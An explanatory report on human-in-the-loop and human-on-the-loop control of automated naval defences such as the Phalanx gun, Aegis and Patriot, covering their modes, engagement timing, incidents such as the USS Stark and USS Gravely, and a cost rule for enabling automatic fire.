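# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control of Autonomous Defences: Naval Close-In Weapons and Cyber Defence

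## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of sharing a decision between a person and a machine that could make it alone. The usual military example is the close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range, radar-directed weapon that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. The main American one is a gun called the Phalanx, which detects incoming objects by radar, tracks them by computer and aims itself. The crew can set it to fire only if a sailor presses a button, which is human-in-the-loop control, or to fire unless a sailor presses a button to stop it, which is human-on-the-loop control.

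The difference is clearest when the sailor does nothing, perhaps because he is overloaded or still trying to identify the blip on his screen. If the gun needs his approval, it won't fire, and a real missile will get through. If he can only veto, the gun will fire even if the blip is a friendly helicopter.

Defenders of computer networks choose between similar arrangements. Their software can require an analyst's approval before it cuts a suspect laptop off from the network, or it can cut the laptop off automatically while the analyst watches.

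For weapons, the definitions run like this. A human is in the loop when the machine may find and track a target but a person must approve each engagement, meaning each decision to fire on a particular target. A human is on the loop when the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the machine selects and engages with no person able to intervene in time. (The words "in time" matter. A supervisor with a stop button and half a second to use it is, for practical purposes, out of the loop.)

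### Where the terms come from

The loop was originally an engineer's control loop, in which a machine measures something, acts on the measurement, then measures the effect of its action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces "human in the loop" as far back as a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems roughly into those with a human in the loop and those without, with no category in between.

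By 2009, US Air Force planners were using the phrase "on the loop". They expected computers on unmanned aircraft to complete a cycle of observing and deciding in millionths of a second or less, far too fast for a person to approve each step, and they wrote that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions and keeping the power to override them. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced their plan, but officers kept using the phrase. In February 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American aerospace defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide fast enough.

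The three-way scheme appears in full in *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A robotic weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. One with a human on the loop does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop does so with no human input. DiNapoli still takes his definitions from that report. The two organisations did not claim to have coined the terms, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) notes that many other sources spoke of human-in-the-loop weapons in the same sense.

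### The Pentagon's three categories

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued its own first public policy on autonomy in weapons. DiNapoli notes that the word "loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy. (It does appear in the Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of April 2026 contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems with future ones in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it.)

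The current version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has these categories instead:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2012 version said "human-supervised".

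Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

The loop terms name three separate categories, whereas the Pentagon places one of its categories inside another. Under its directive, every operator-supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon, and a weapon that nobody can stop has no special name. An official who talks about "autonomous weapons" may therefore mean a ship's gun with a sailor watching it, while a campaigner who hears the phrase thinks of a weapon with nobody supervising it.

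Human Rights Watch instead calls the Phalanx an "automatic" defence, because the gun runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and it excludes such weapons from the ban it wants. That distinction is hard to apply. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, define an automated function as one that follows a fixed sequence and an autonomous function as one that can choose between courses of action based on sensor data. They use the same component, the command module of an air defence system, as their example of both. They add that people in this debate may prefer "automated" because it suggests more human control. The distinction changes little for the sailor at the console, since the gun fires without his approval whichever term is used.

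"Semi-autonomous" is also wider than "in the loop". The Pentagon's category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target on their own after launch. A person chooses the target, but the definition does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back. The category also includes target groups, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, so one human decision can cover many engagements. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one under the original approval.

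It does specify that a general class or type of target, such as one model of aircraft, does not count as a specific group. A ship's gun with standing permission to shoot at anything that flies like an anti-ship missile therefore does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because that permission covers a class.

The Pentagon judges operator supervision by what the designers intended the operator to be able to do, while Human Rights Watch judges it by how much supervision there really is. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it technically has a human on the loop but the supervision is too limited to be meaningful. The same gun can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Human Rights Watch's test is the better guide to what will happen when something goes wrong, but it is much harder to apply from a specification sheet.

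The directive exempts cyberspace capabilities, so its categories do not officially apply to network defence. Comparisons between a ship's gun and security software therefore have to use the loop terms. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 definitions may change.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision and the computer only carries it out. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the choosing, first by listing options and eventually by picking an action that the person is free to ignore. At level 5 it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it picks an action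 and tells the person in time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did. Above level 7 the report becomes optional, and at level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

Human-in-the-loop control of a gun is at level 5 and human-on-the-loop control is at level 6. The computer does nearly all the same work at both levels (it finds the target, picks it and aims), but if the person does nothing, the gun holds its fire at level 5 and shoots at level 6.

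| Type of control | Nearest Pentagon category | Level on the 1978 scale | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | 5 | The weapon holds its fire |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | 6 | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | 7 to 10 | The weapon fires |

Level 6 requires the warning to arrive early enough for the sailor to use it. If a gun shows him its target only as it opens fire, the arrangement is close to level 7, except that he can still cut the burst short. "On the loop" thus covers everything from a veto with ample time to something close to a notification. Bode and Watts make a similar point with a spectrum that runs from remote control to full autonomy. They label the broad middle "complex human-machine interaction" because the quality of human supervision there varies so much from system to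 system.

### One machine, several labels

Whether the Phalanx is an in-the-loop or an on-the-loop weapon depends on how the crew has set it. The labels describe a mode of use, so the label for a single machine can change, even within a day. DiNapoli quotes a comment by the legal scholar Brian Cox on a weapon system that could work with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator".

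Standing procedure, rather than a switch, can also determine the choice, and it can require more human control than the machine needs. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

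For approval purposes, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon. A gun that can switch between the two stays in that category even while a sailor is approving every shot. Unlike the loop label, which describes what the crew is doing at the time, the category depends on what the weapon's intended modes allow.

A deeper difficulty, which DiNapoli stresses, is that the label depends on which process is being described. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because he steers and decides when to turn the system on. If the process is keeping the distance, he is only on the loop. People have stretched the terms a long way in both directions. James Baker, the author of a book on AI and national security,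 holds that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has described a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes. His example is C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator described the job as pressing a button that authorises the weapon to track, target and destroy the incoming round, with very little time to think. This formally counts as human approval, but some critics would say the human is out of the loop.

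DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the vocabulary and ask how much meaningful control people keep over the whole system, from design onward. He has a strong case when the task is choosing targets across a war, but a ship's gun is a simpler subject. He grants that the loop may still be useful for describing "solitary, isolated, and defined" cycles of decision, and it is hard to find a better example than the decision whether to fire a ship's gun at one incoming object. Applied to a single engagement, the terms are clear enough to use. They specify who has to act for the gun to fire or to stop, but not whether that person understands what he is looking at.

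### The vocabulary of ship defence

An anti-ship missile steers itself to a ship at the end of its flight, usually with a small radar in its nose. Many types fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are perhaps 20 or 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a typical speed for slower types, the crew then has between one and two minutes before impact.

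Navies defend against these missiles in layers. Fighter aircraft and long-range missiles engage them far out, and shorter-range missiles engage any that get through. Closer in, the ship tries to jam or fool an incoming missile's radar. It can fire chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that acts as a radar decoy but also shows up on friendly radars. The close-in weapon is the last layer, covering the final kilometre or two, when there is no time to consult anyone else about a decision.

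The officers and sailors who run the defence sit in the combat information centre (CIC), a darkened compartment full of consoles. The consoles show tracks, which are the computer's running records of each object's position, course and speed. The crew tells friends from enemies using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that prompts a device on an aircraft to send back a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the device may be broken, switched off or on the wrong setting.

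Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that set out when a crew may use force, against what and on whose authority. A sailor who must approve each shot can apply them just before the gun fires, but if the gun fires by itself, the captain must apply them beforehand, when deciding whether to let it do so.

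## What does the mode switch on a ship's close-in gun change?

The mode switch on a Phalanx determines whether a sailor has to fire the gun. In both manual and automatic mode, the gun's own radars and computer find an object, check whether it counts as a threat and track it. The sequence then stops in manual mode until a sailor fires. In automatic mode, the gun fires without waiting for a sailor and repeats the sequence if more missiles are coming.

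### One engagement, step by step

A Phalanx mount carries two radars. The upper one, the search radar, turns 90 times a minute. It picks up an incoming missile about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away, and the computer starts tracking the missile, according to an essay on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

The computer next compares the track with the engagement criteria, the preset limits that an object must meet before the system treats it as a target. The essay lists three:

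- The object must be getting closer. The computer discards anything moving away from the ship.
- Its heading and speed must allow it to manoeuvre into the ship.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust by hand.

The computer then ranks the objects that pass. In automatic control, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the version called Block 1, which entered service in 1988, ranks the first six threats at about 9 kilometres. (A "block" is a major upgrade of the gun.)

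None of the three criteria concerns who owns the object, and Phalanx does not recognise the IFF replies that friendly aircraft send. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship can therefore meet all three criteria.

The lower radar, which tracks the target, locks on at about 9 kilometres. The gun opens fire at about 3.6 kilometres, shooting 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. The rounds are solid metal with no explosive, so they have to hit the missile itself. They either set off its warhead or damage the airframe enough for the rushing air to tear it apart.

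In closed-loop spotting, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds while the gun fires, and the computer shifts the barrels to bring the two together. According to the NavWeaps essay, this usually puts the third round on target, which is hard to believe. At the higher rate of fire, the first round has travelled only about 30 metres when the third leaves the gun, so there is almost nothing to correct yet. Later rounds in a burst must benefit far more.

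The next step is kill assessment. The computer counts a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar because it has blown up or hit the sea, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or ceases fire, and the search continues. A mistake at this step wastes ammunition that the ship may need a moment later. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the higher firing rate, and reloading can take several minutes.

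The table shows the time before impact at each of these distances for a missile travelling at 300 metres a second and for one at twice the speed of sound (about 680 metres a second). The distances are approximate, and FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the gun's range as classified.

| Step | Distance from ship | Time left, slower missile | Time left, faster missile |
|---|---|---|---|
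| Search radar picks up the missile | 18.5 km | 62 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9 km | 30 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Gun opens fire | 3.6 km | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Maximum effective range on NavWeaps | 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

### Where manual mode stops

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual, says that in manual mode the computer identifies the target as a threat and gives a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator then fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer program determines the target, engages it and assesses the kill without the operator.

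In manual mode, the operator therefore rules on candidates the computer has already picked, rather than searching for targets himself. He can refuse a bad recommendation, but he may never get a recommendation about a real threat that falls outside the criteria. For instance, a missile slower than the minimum speed should produce no "recommend fire" in manual mode and no shot in automatic. Switching to manual protects friendly ships and aircraft if the criteria are too loose, but it doesn't help the ship if they are too tight.

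The operator can add information that the gun lacks. Another console in the combat information centre may show an IFF reply, or someone may know that a helicopter is due back. But he needs time to use that information, and the manual does not specify when the indication appears. If it appears as soon as the tracking radar locks on, he has about 18 seconds before the gun would have opened fire in automatic mode, or about 8 seconds against the faster missile. If it appears only when the target comes within range, every second he spends deciding reduces the time left for shooting.

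It also leaves open how much the computer does after the operator fires. The operator might have to end the burst, or the computer might end it after registering a kill. In the second case, manual mode would be much more automatic than its name implies.

Bode and Watts use a scale of human control that counts a person as in the loop if they deliberate about a specific target or choose from a list that a program suggests. In this kind of manual mode, the program selects the target and the person only approves it. Bode and Watts class that person as on the loop, one level above someone with a time-limited veto, because the person monitors the system, reacts to targets it suggests and steps in only when necessary. They add that time pressure can merge the two levels, since an approval at machine speed amounts in practice to a time-limited veto. This is a fair warning about the quality of the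 approval, but if the operator freezes, a gun that needs approval holds its fire, while a gun subject only to a veto shoots. This report therefore counts manual mode as in the loop.

### Standby, hold fire and the control panels

In standby, the setting below manual mode, the gun has power but is not ready to engage. The automatic sequence described on NavWeaps starts with the gun switched on and in automatic mode, its magazine loaded and ammunition fed to the barrels. A gun in standby won't fire however clear the threat, so there is no shot for anyone to approve or veto. The Phalanx on the American frigate USS Stark was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987. The crew thus chooses among three settings: standby, in which the gun doesn't fire; manual, in which it fires if someone approves; and automatic, in which it fires unless someone objects.

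Sailors can operate the gun from a local control panel near the mount or a remote one in the combat information centre, where the crew also tracks the wider tactical situation. The local panel is mainly for checking that the system works. Early versions needed a crew of three. Later ones may have a single sailor at the monitoring station, but reloading takes more people.

Hold fire is an order or control that stops or prevents an engagement. The Phalanx training manual describes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target. Overriding one engagement does not take the gun out of automatic mode, so it may go on to engage the next object that meets the criteria. The manual does not specify how quickly the override works once the gun is firing. The gun can fire continuously or in set bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and a 100-round burst lasts between 1.3 and 2 seconds.

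A warship's captain has authority over its weapons and can delegate it to an officer on watch, but neither the training manual nor the reference works on the gun specify who may switch a Phalanx to automatic. They also omit the usual speed limits, the orders that go with each mode and the share of time guns spend in each. Bode and Watts warn that a weapon's automatic features reveal little about how it is used unless one also knows the rules of engagement, which change with the situation and are often secret.

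FAS reports that on ships with the Baseline 2C upgrade, the ship's command system, rather than the gun's own panel, controls the gun's sensors and its use of modes during integrated operations. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes continuing work to integrate the gun with Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers.

The Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy built for ships without Aegis, offers a similar choice of modes for a whole set of weapons. It combines tracks from the ship's separate sensors, including the IFF equipment that a Phalanx lacks. In its advisory mode, it displays "recommend engage" to its operators. In automatic mode, it can fire guns and missiles, jam a missile's radar and launch decoys, alone or in combination. Switching this system to automatic hands the computer much more control than switching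 a single gun does, although the computer also has better information about what it is shooting at.

### Boats and helicopters

Early Phalanx guns were designed to counter missiles and fast aircraft. The Block 1B version, which first went to sea in 1999, added a heat-sensing camera on the side of the mount and a surface mode for engaging small boats. The camera also helps the gun engage helicopters and other slow aircraft.

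Operators have more control when the gun is used against small boats than they do in manual mode against a missile, where the computer has already chosen the target. Watts and Bode (2021) report in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* that early Block 1B guns needed a person to point them at small boats using the optical sensors. The control stations that came with the upgrade let operators follow a target on a screen and identify it before engaging.

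There is also more time for it, because a boat doing 40 knots takes nearly three minutes to cover the last 3.6 kilometres. The criteria for missiles would work poorly for boats, since a fishing vessel and an attacker can have the same speed and course.

It is unclear whether later Block 1B guns can engage boats without this help. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017), a fact sheet from the maker of the gun itself, advertises "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment, but does not distinguish boats from missiles. The camera also helps the radar against missiles, so its presence does not show whether the gun can engage boats autonomously.

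### Aegis: writing the rules in advance

A single switch would be crude for Aegis, which controls both long-range missiles and shorter-range weapons and can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. Some of those targets may be missiles seconds from the ship, and others distant airliners.

Commanders deal with this by writing rules in advance, known as doctrine statements. Each statement pairs conditions on a track's features, such as its position, height, speed and identity, with the action the system should take on any track that meets them. A statement has no effect until the crew activates it, and the crew can later deactivate it.

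Suppose a ship expects missiles from a hostile coast to the east, and its captain approves a statement that covers any track from that direction that is below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, closing on the ship and sending no friendly IFF reply. If the statement were active for automatic engagement, the ship would fire at such a track unless someone intervened. Firing at an aircraft west of the ship at an altitude of 8,000 metres would still require a human decision.

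The Phalanx switch sets one mode for everything that meets the gun's criteria. With doctrine statements, a crew can be in the loop for one kind of target and on the loop for another at the same time. But someone has to foresee what each statement will cover and how active statements will interact. Real statements are secret, so outsiders can't judge how narrow they usually are.

A rule can also use only what the system can measure or what people have entered. Bode and Watts cite a 1988 Pentagon investigation that found Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type at the time. So a statement about "hostile fighters" would have depended on a person to identify the track as a fighter.

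### Patriot: two ways to launch

Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, has modes closer to those of the Phalanx. In semi-automatic mode, its computer does most of the detecting, tracking and ranking of targets, but a person must approve the launch. In automatic mode, the system can launch by itself while the crew supervises. Three people run the system from a vehicle called the engagement control station, the only crewed part of a Patriot battery.

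The published descriptions of Patriot that Watts and Bode collect look contradictory because they describe different modes. A Washington think tank calls the system nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person, which fits semi-automatic mode. The BBC reports that the system can be automated while an operator keeps the power to override it, which fits automatic mode. Raytheon, the manufacturer, advertised a "man-in-the-loop (human) override" in 2005, a phrase that suggests both modes.

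The kind of target limits the choice of mode. Software upgrades in the late 1980s enabled Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. John Hawley, who helped develop the system and has studied it at length, argues that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Aircraft usually leave more time and are more likely to be friendly. A battery that faces both at once has to respond quickly to missiles without firing on friendly aircraft. A later section covers the 2003 accidents in which Patriots shot down two allied aircraft.

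### Goalkeeper: a Dutch equivalent

The Goalkeeper, from the Dutch branch of Thales, does the same job as the Phalanx with a larger 30-millimetre gun. One radar detects targets, and another tracks them and directs the fire. According to Thales, the system works automatically from surveillance to destruction, then selects the next priority target. Watts and Bode report that it responds in 5 to 6 seconds and can track up to 30 targets and prioritise four for engagement.

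The response time in automatic mode is the interval between detecting a target and engaging it. If an operator had to approve the shot and took 5 seconds to do so, that time would roughly double.

A modernisation that finished its sea trials in 2018 brought new algorithms and a better camera. According to Dutch reporting, it made detection and switching between targets faster. It also upgraded the console so that an operator could track and engage fast boats manually. The two guns thus have much the same division of labour, with automatic fire available against missiles and a person closely involved against boats.

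### How common are switchable modes?

Watts and Bode's catalogue covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and six for use against ballistic missiles. In the accompanying study, Bode and Watts conclude that such systems generally work in either manual or automatic mode. They report both modes in their entries on Phalanx, the Russian Buk and Israel's Iron Dome, and treat this as normal for the field.

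The evidence supports "common" and perhaps "usual", but not an exact count or percentage. For six of the systems, among them China's HQ-9 and Britain's Sea Ceptor, the researchers found little or nothing public about automation. They also had to rely heavily on manufacturers, whose claims can clash. General Dynamics advertises Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can do everything from search to kill assessment autonomously, but Thales describes Goalkeeper in nearly the same terms.

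The entries do show how much the arrangements vary in detail.

| System | What the person does, as reported | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rapier FSC (Britain, land) | Engages after the radar has identified an enemy | 6 seconds |
| Crotale NG (France, land and sea) | Has a time-limited veto | 6 seconds |
| Sea Wolf (Britain, sea) | Can overrule a launch that the system has begun | No data |
| AK-630M (Russia, sea) | Can stay in the loop, but the gun does not need supervision | No data |
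| MANTIS (Germany, land) | Activates the system, then can only watch or shut it down | 4 to 5 seconds |

Even a system with a person in the loop may leave that person very little time to decide. The US Department of Defense has presented Iron Dome as always having a person in the loop. In 2018 the head of Israel's air defences said that his crew had five seconds to decide during one engagement.

### Setting the criteria, enabling the mode and stopping a shot

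In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British parliament that a human authorises every release of weapons in UK operations. He said this included the few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, that acquire their own targets. His statement is true of a Phalanx in manual mode. In automatic mode nobody authorises the individual shots, so the statement is true only if switching the gun to that mode counts as authorising everything it then fires at.

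Whether it should count depends on which human decision one has in mind.

The first step is setting the criteria, which several people share. Engineers write the threat logic, a Phalanx operator can adjust the speed limits, and an Aegis commander approves doctrine statements. They decide about kinds of object, perhaps long before a real one appears. Their mistakes affect every mode, because even an operator who approves each shot sees only the objects that meet the criteria.

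The person who enables the mode on the day can consider where the ship is, which aircraft are nearby and how likely an attack seems, none of which the engineers could know. But that person does not know which object will come next, and is giving permission in advance for every track that meets the criteria. The permission lasts until someone withdraws it.

Of these decisions, only stopping a shot concerns a particular object. The supervisor may have better information than those who made the earlier decisions, such as an IFF reply or a pilot's voice on the radio. But he has the least time, and he must override a system that appears to be working normally. In manual mode, he could prevent the shot by withholding approval.

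Each of the three can easily fall to a different person. A captain may have good reasons to enable automatic mode, but the gun may be using speed limits that another officer set for different waters, and a sailor who had no say in either decision may be left to notice that the approaching track is friendly.

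## Why is automatic fire enabled only when an attack is expected?

Automatic fire saves a ship a few seconds if a missile is coming, but it endangers friendly aircraft for as long as it is on. Crews therefore tend to wait for some sign of a threat before enabling it, even though the weapon is designed for speed. Kunstmann describes close-in weapons as a way to respond faster than people can. *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, from JAPCC, a NATO research centre on air power, notes that guns such as Phalanx can fire within seconds of detecting a target, but only if someone has activated automatic fire.

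### How much warning the horizon allows

With heights in metres, the greatest distance at which a ship's radar can pick up a low-flying missile over the curve of the earth is:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The formula has two square roots because a beam that just grazes the sea touches it at a point between the ship and the missile. The antenna's height determines how far that point is from the ship, and the missile's height determines how far beyond the point the missile can be. Without an atmosphere, the constant would be 3.57, which follows from the earth's radius. Air normally bends radar waves slightly downwards, which raises the constant to 4.12.

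For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the horizon is about 27.6 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes 32 seconds. The slower missile crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, where the Phalanx is effective, in 5 seconds, and the faster one in 1.8 seconds.

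Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres moves the horizon out to about 35 kilometres, but this adds only 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. If the slower missile flies at 3 metres instead of 5, the ship loses 7 seconds.

The 92 seconds is also a best case, because the radar has to distinguish the missile from reflections off the waves and the computer needs several detections to form a track. The Phalanx's own search radar typically picks up the missile at 18.5 kilometres, when 30 of the 92 seconds have already passed.

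A low-flying missile also leaves little room for defence in layers. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a Los Angeles Times guide from the 1991 Gulf War, listed a ship's defences by distance, with long-range missiles at 40 to 60 miles, five-inch guns at 8 to 13 miles, jamming and chaff at less than 2 miles, and the Phalanx at 1 mile. The outermost layer was for shooting down the aircraft that carried the attacking missiles, and a missile that first appears at 27.6 kilometres (17 miles) is already well inside it. Unless an aircraft or another ship has reported the missile earlier, the crew has a minute and a half to use all the remaining layers.

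### The interception by USS Gravely

On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down, but did not name the weapon it used. According to four officials cited in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, the missile came within a mile of the ship and Gravely used its Phalanx, the first such use since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles in late 2023. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

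Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or just over 300 metres a second. At that speed, a missile would reach the ship in 42 seconds from eight miles away and in about 5 seconds from one mile away.

It is still unclear why the missile got so close. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed the Phalanx's role but would not comment on why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. The official rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

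It is also unclear from the public accounts which mode the gun was in. If it opened fire at its usual 3.6 kilometres, it destroyed the missile about six and a half seconds later. That timing is consistent with automatic fire, but also with an operator approving the shot as soon as the missile came into range. An operator who took five seconds to decide would have left the gun about a second and a half to fire. The case shows that even a modern destroyer sometimes has to rely on its last layer of defence, but it is weaker evidence that this layer has to be automatic.

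### When several missiles arrive together

Each second of human delay does more harm in a saturation attack, because a delay on one target leaves less time for the next. Suppose three missiles arrive together at 300 metres a second, and the gun needs four seconds (an illustrative figure) to destroy one, register the kill and swing to another. It opens fire 12 seconds before impact, so in automatic mode it has just enough time to destroy all three.

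Suppose that in manual mode the operator approves the first target before it comes into range, but then needs 3 seconds to approve each new target after the gun finishes engaging the previous one. The gun destroys the first missile after 4 seconds and the second after 11. The third hits the ship at 12 seconds.

Against missiles travelling at 850 metres a second, the firing window lasts only about 4 seconds. The gun can deal with one missile in either mode, because automatic fire removes the operator's delay but not the gun's own. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* mentions the Phalanx's weakness against supersonic missiles and salvos, and reports that the US Navy increasingly supplements or replaces the gun with longer-range guided missiles.

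On 7 May 2026 Iran launched a mixed attack of this kind on three US destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz, using missiles, drones and small boats. According to officials cited in CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire*, the ships fired their five-inch guns and close-in weapons during a fight of several hours. Sailors fired machine guns from the decks, and Apache helicopters fired missiles at the boats. CENTCOM (2026) reported that no American ship was hit. The officials did not specify what the close-in weapons fired at or in which mode, but a crew watching a swarm of boats might be slow to approve a shot at a missile.

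Such pressure has led some commanders to want less human approval. In Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025), Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, argued that future defences will have to destroy large numbers of drones and missiles without human involvement. He set the demanding condition that the system must first be able to identify the threat accurately.

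### What automatic fire puts at risk

Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the frigate USS Stark when Iraqi missiles hit it in May 1987. Three days later, he told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The investigation later released by the U.S. Navy (2018) found that the gun was in standby that night, but his reason for avoiding automatic applies to that setting too. In *Stark Tragedy*, the military writer Summers defended him and argued that leaving the gun on automatic would have been a dereliction of duty because friendly aircraft were common in the area.

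The gun cannot read an IFF reply, so a friendly jet is safe only if it doesn't look like a missile. The ship's own helicopter is also at risk because it has to fly low and towards the ship to land. A high minimum speed in the engagement criteria would exclude the helicopter, but it would also exclude a slow attack drone.

Cruising airliners fly far above the gun's reach, but an airliner descending towards a coastal airport can come much closer. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* links to an earlier story about sailors talking to a Phalanx as it targeted a Boeing 737. The gun did not fire. Tracking an airliner is harmless unless the gun goes on to fire, which it may do in automatic mode.

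Rounds that miss could hit other ships, especially when warships sail in formation. According to National Security Journal, the gun's rounds can travel 5.5 kilometres, far beyond its effective range. NavWeaps explains that the land-based version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, to reduce the danger to civilians and friendly troops. The naval version's solid rounds keep going until they hit something or fall into the sea.

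Automatic mode also endangers the ship's own crew, because the gun can swing round and fire when no one on deck expects it. People have to keep clear of it, which restricts maintenance and helicopter operations and is awkward in a fight like the one at Hormuz, where sailors were on deck firing at boats.

Automatic fire also fits poorly with peacetime rules of engagement. A U.S. Naval Institute article on American encounters with Libya in the 1980s describes peacetime rules based on hostile intent and self-defence. Brindel said that he could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent, and that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly. The gun measures speed, heading and distance, which are at best indirect evidence of intent. A captain who enables automatic fire is deciding beforehand to treat any object with the right measurements as hostile. That is reasonable for something flying 5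 metres above the water at 300 metres a second, but much less so for a jet at 200 metres.

A mistake could also do political damage. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes an American force in the Gulf that worried mainly about mines and "political incidents". Iraq was practically an ally, and its aircraft flew over American ships every day. Shooting one down would have been the kind of embarrassment the force was trying to avoid.

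### A rule for the switch

One can turn the captain's choice into a comparison of expected losses. Call a track "qualifying" if it meets the gun's engagement criteria, and let p be the share of qualifying tracks that are hostile. Lm is the loss if a missile hits the ship, and Lf is the loss from a wrongful engagement. Two more quantities describe the difference between the modes:

- The gain in interceptions is the extra share of hostile tracks that the gun stops in automatic mode compared with manual.
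- The added wrongful engagements are the extra share of harmless tracks that it fires on.

For each qualifying track, automatic mode saves p × Lm × gain on average, because the track has to be hostile and manual mode has to have failed to stop it. It costs (1 − p) × Lf × added wrongful engagements. Automatic fire pays when:

p × Lm × gain > (1 − p) × Lf × added wrongful engagements

Suppose, for illustration, that Lm is 100, Lf is 50, the gain is 0.6 and the added error is 0.05. The left side is then 60p and the right side is 2.5(1 − p), so they are equal when p is 2.5 ÷ 62.5, or 4%. At that probability, one in 25 qualifying tracks is a missile. Automatic mode reduces the expected loss from the missile by 60 and adds an expected loss of 2.5 for each of the 24 harmless tracks, which also totals 60.

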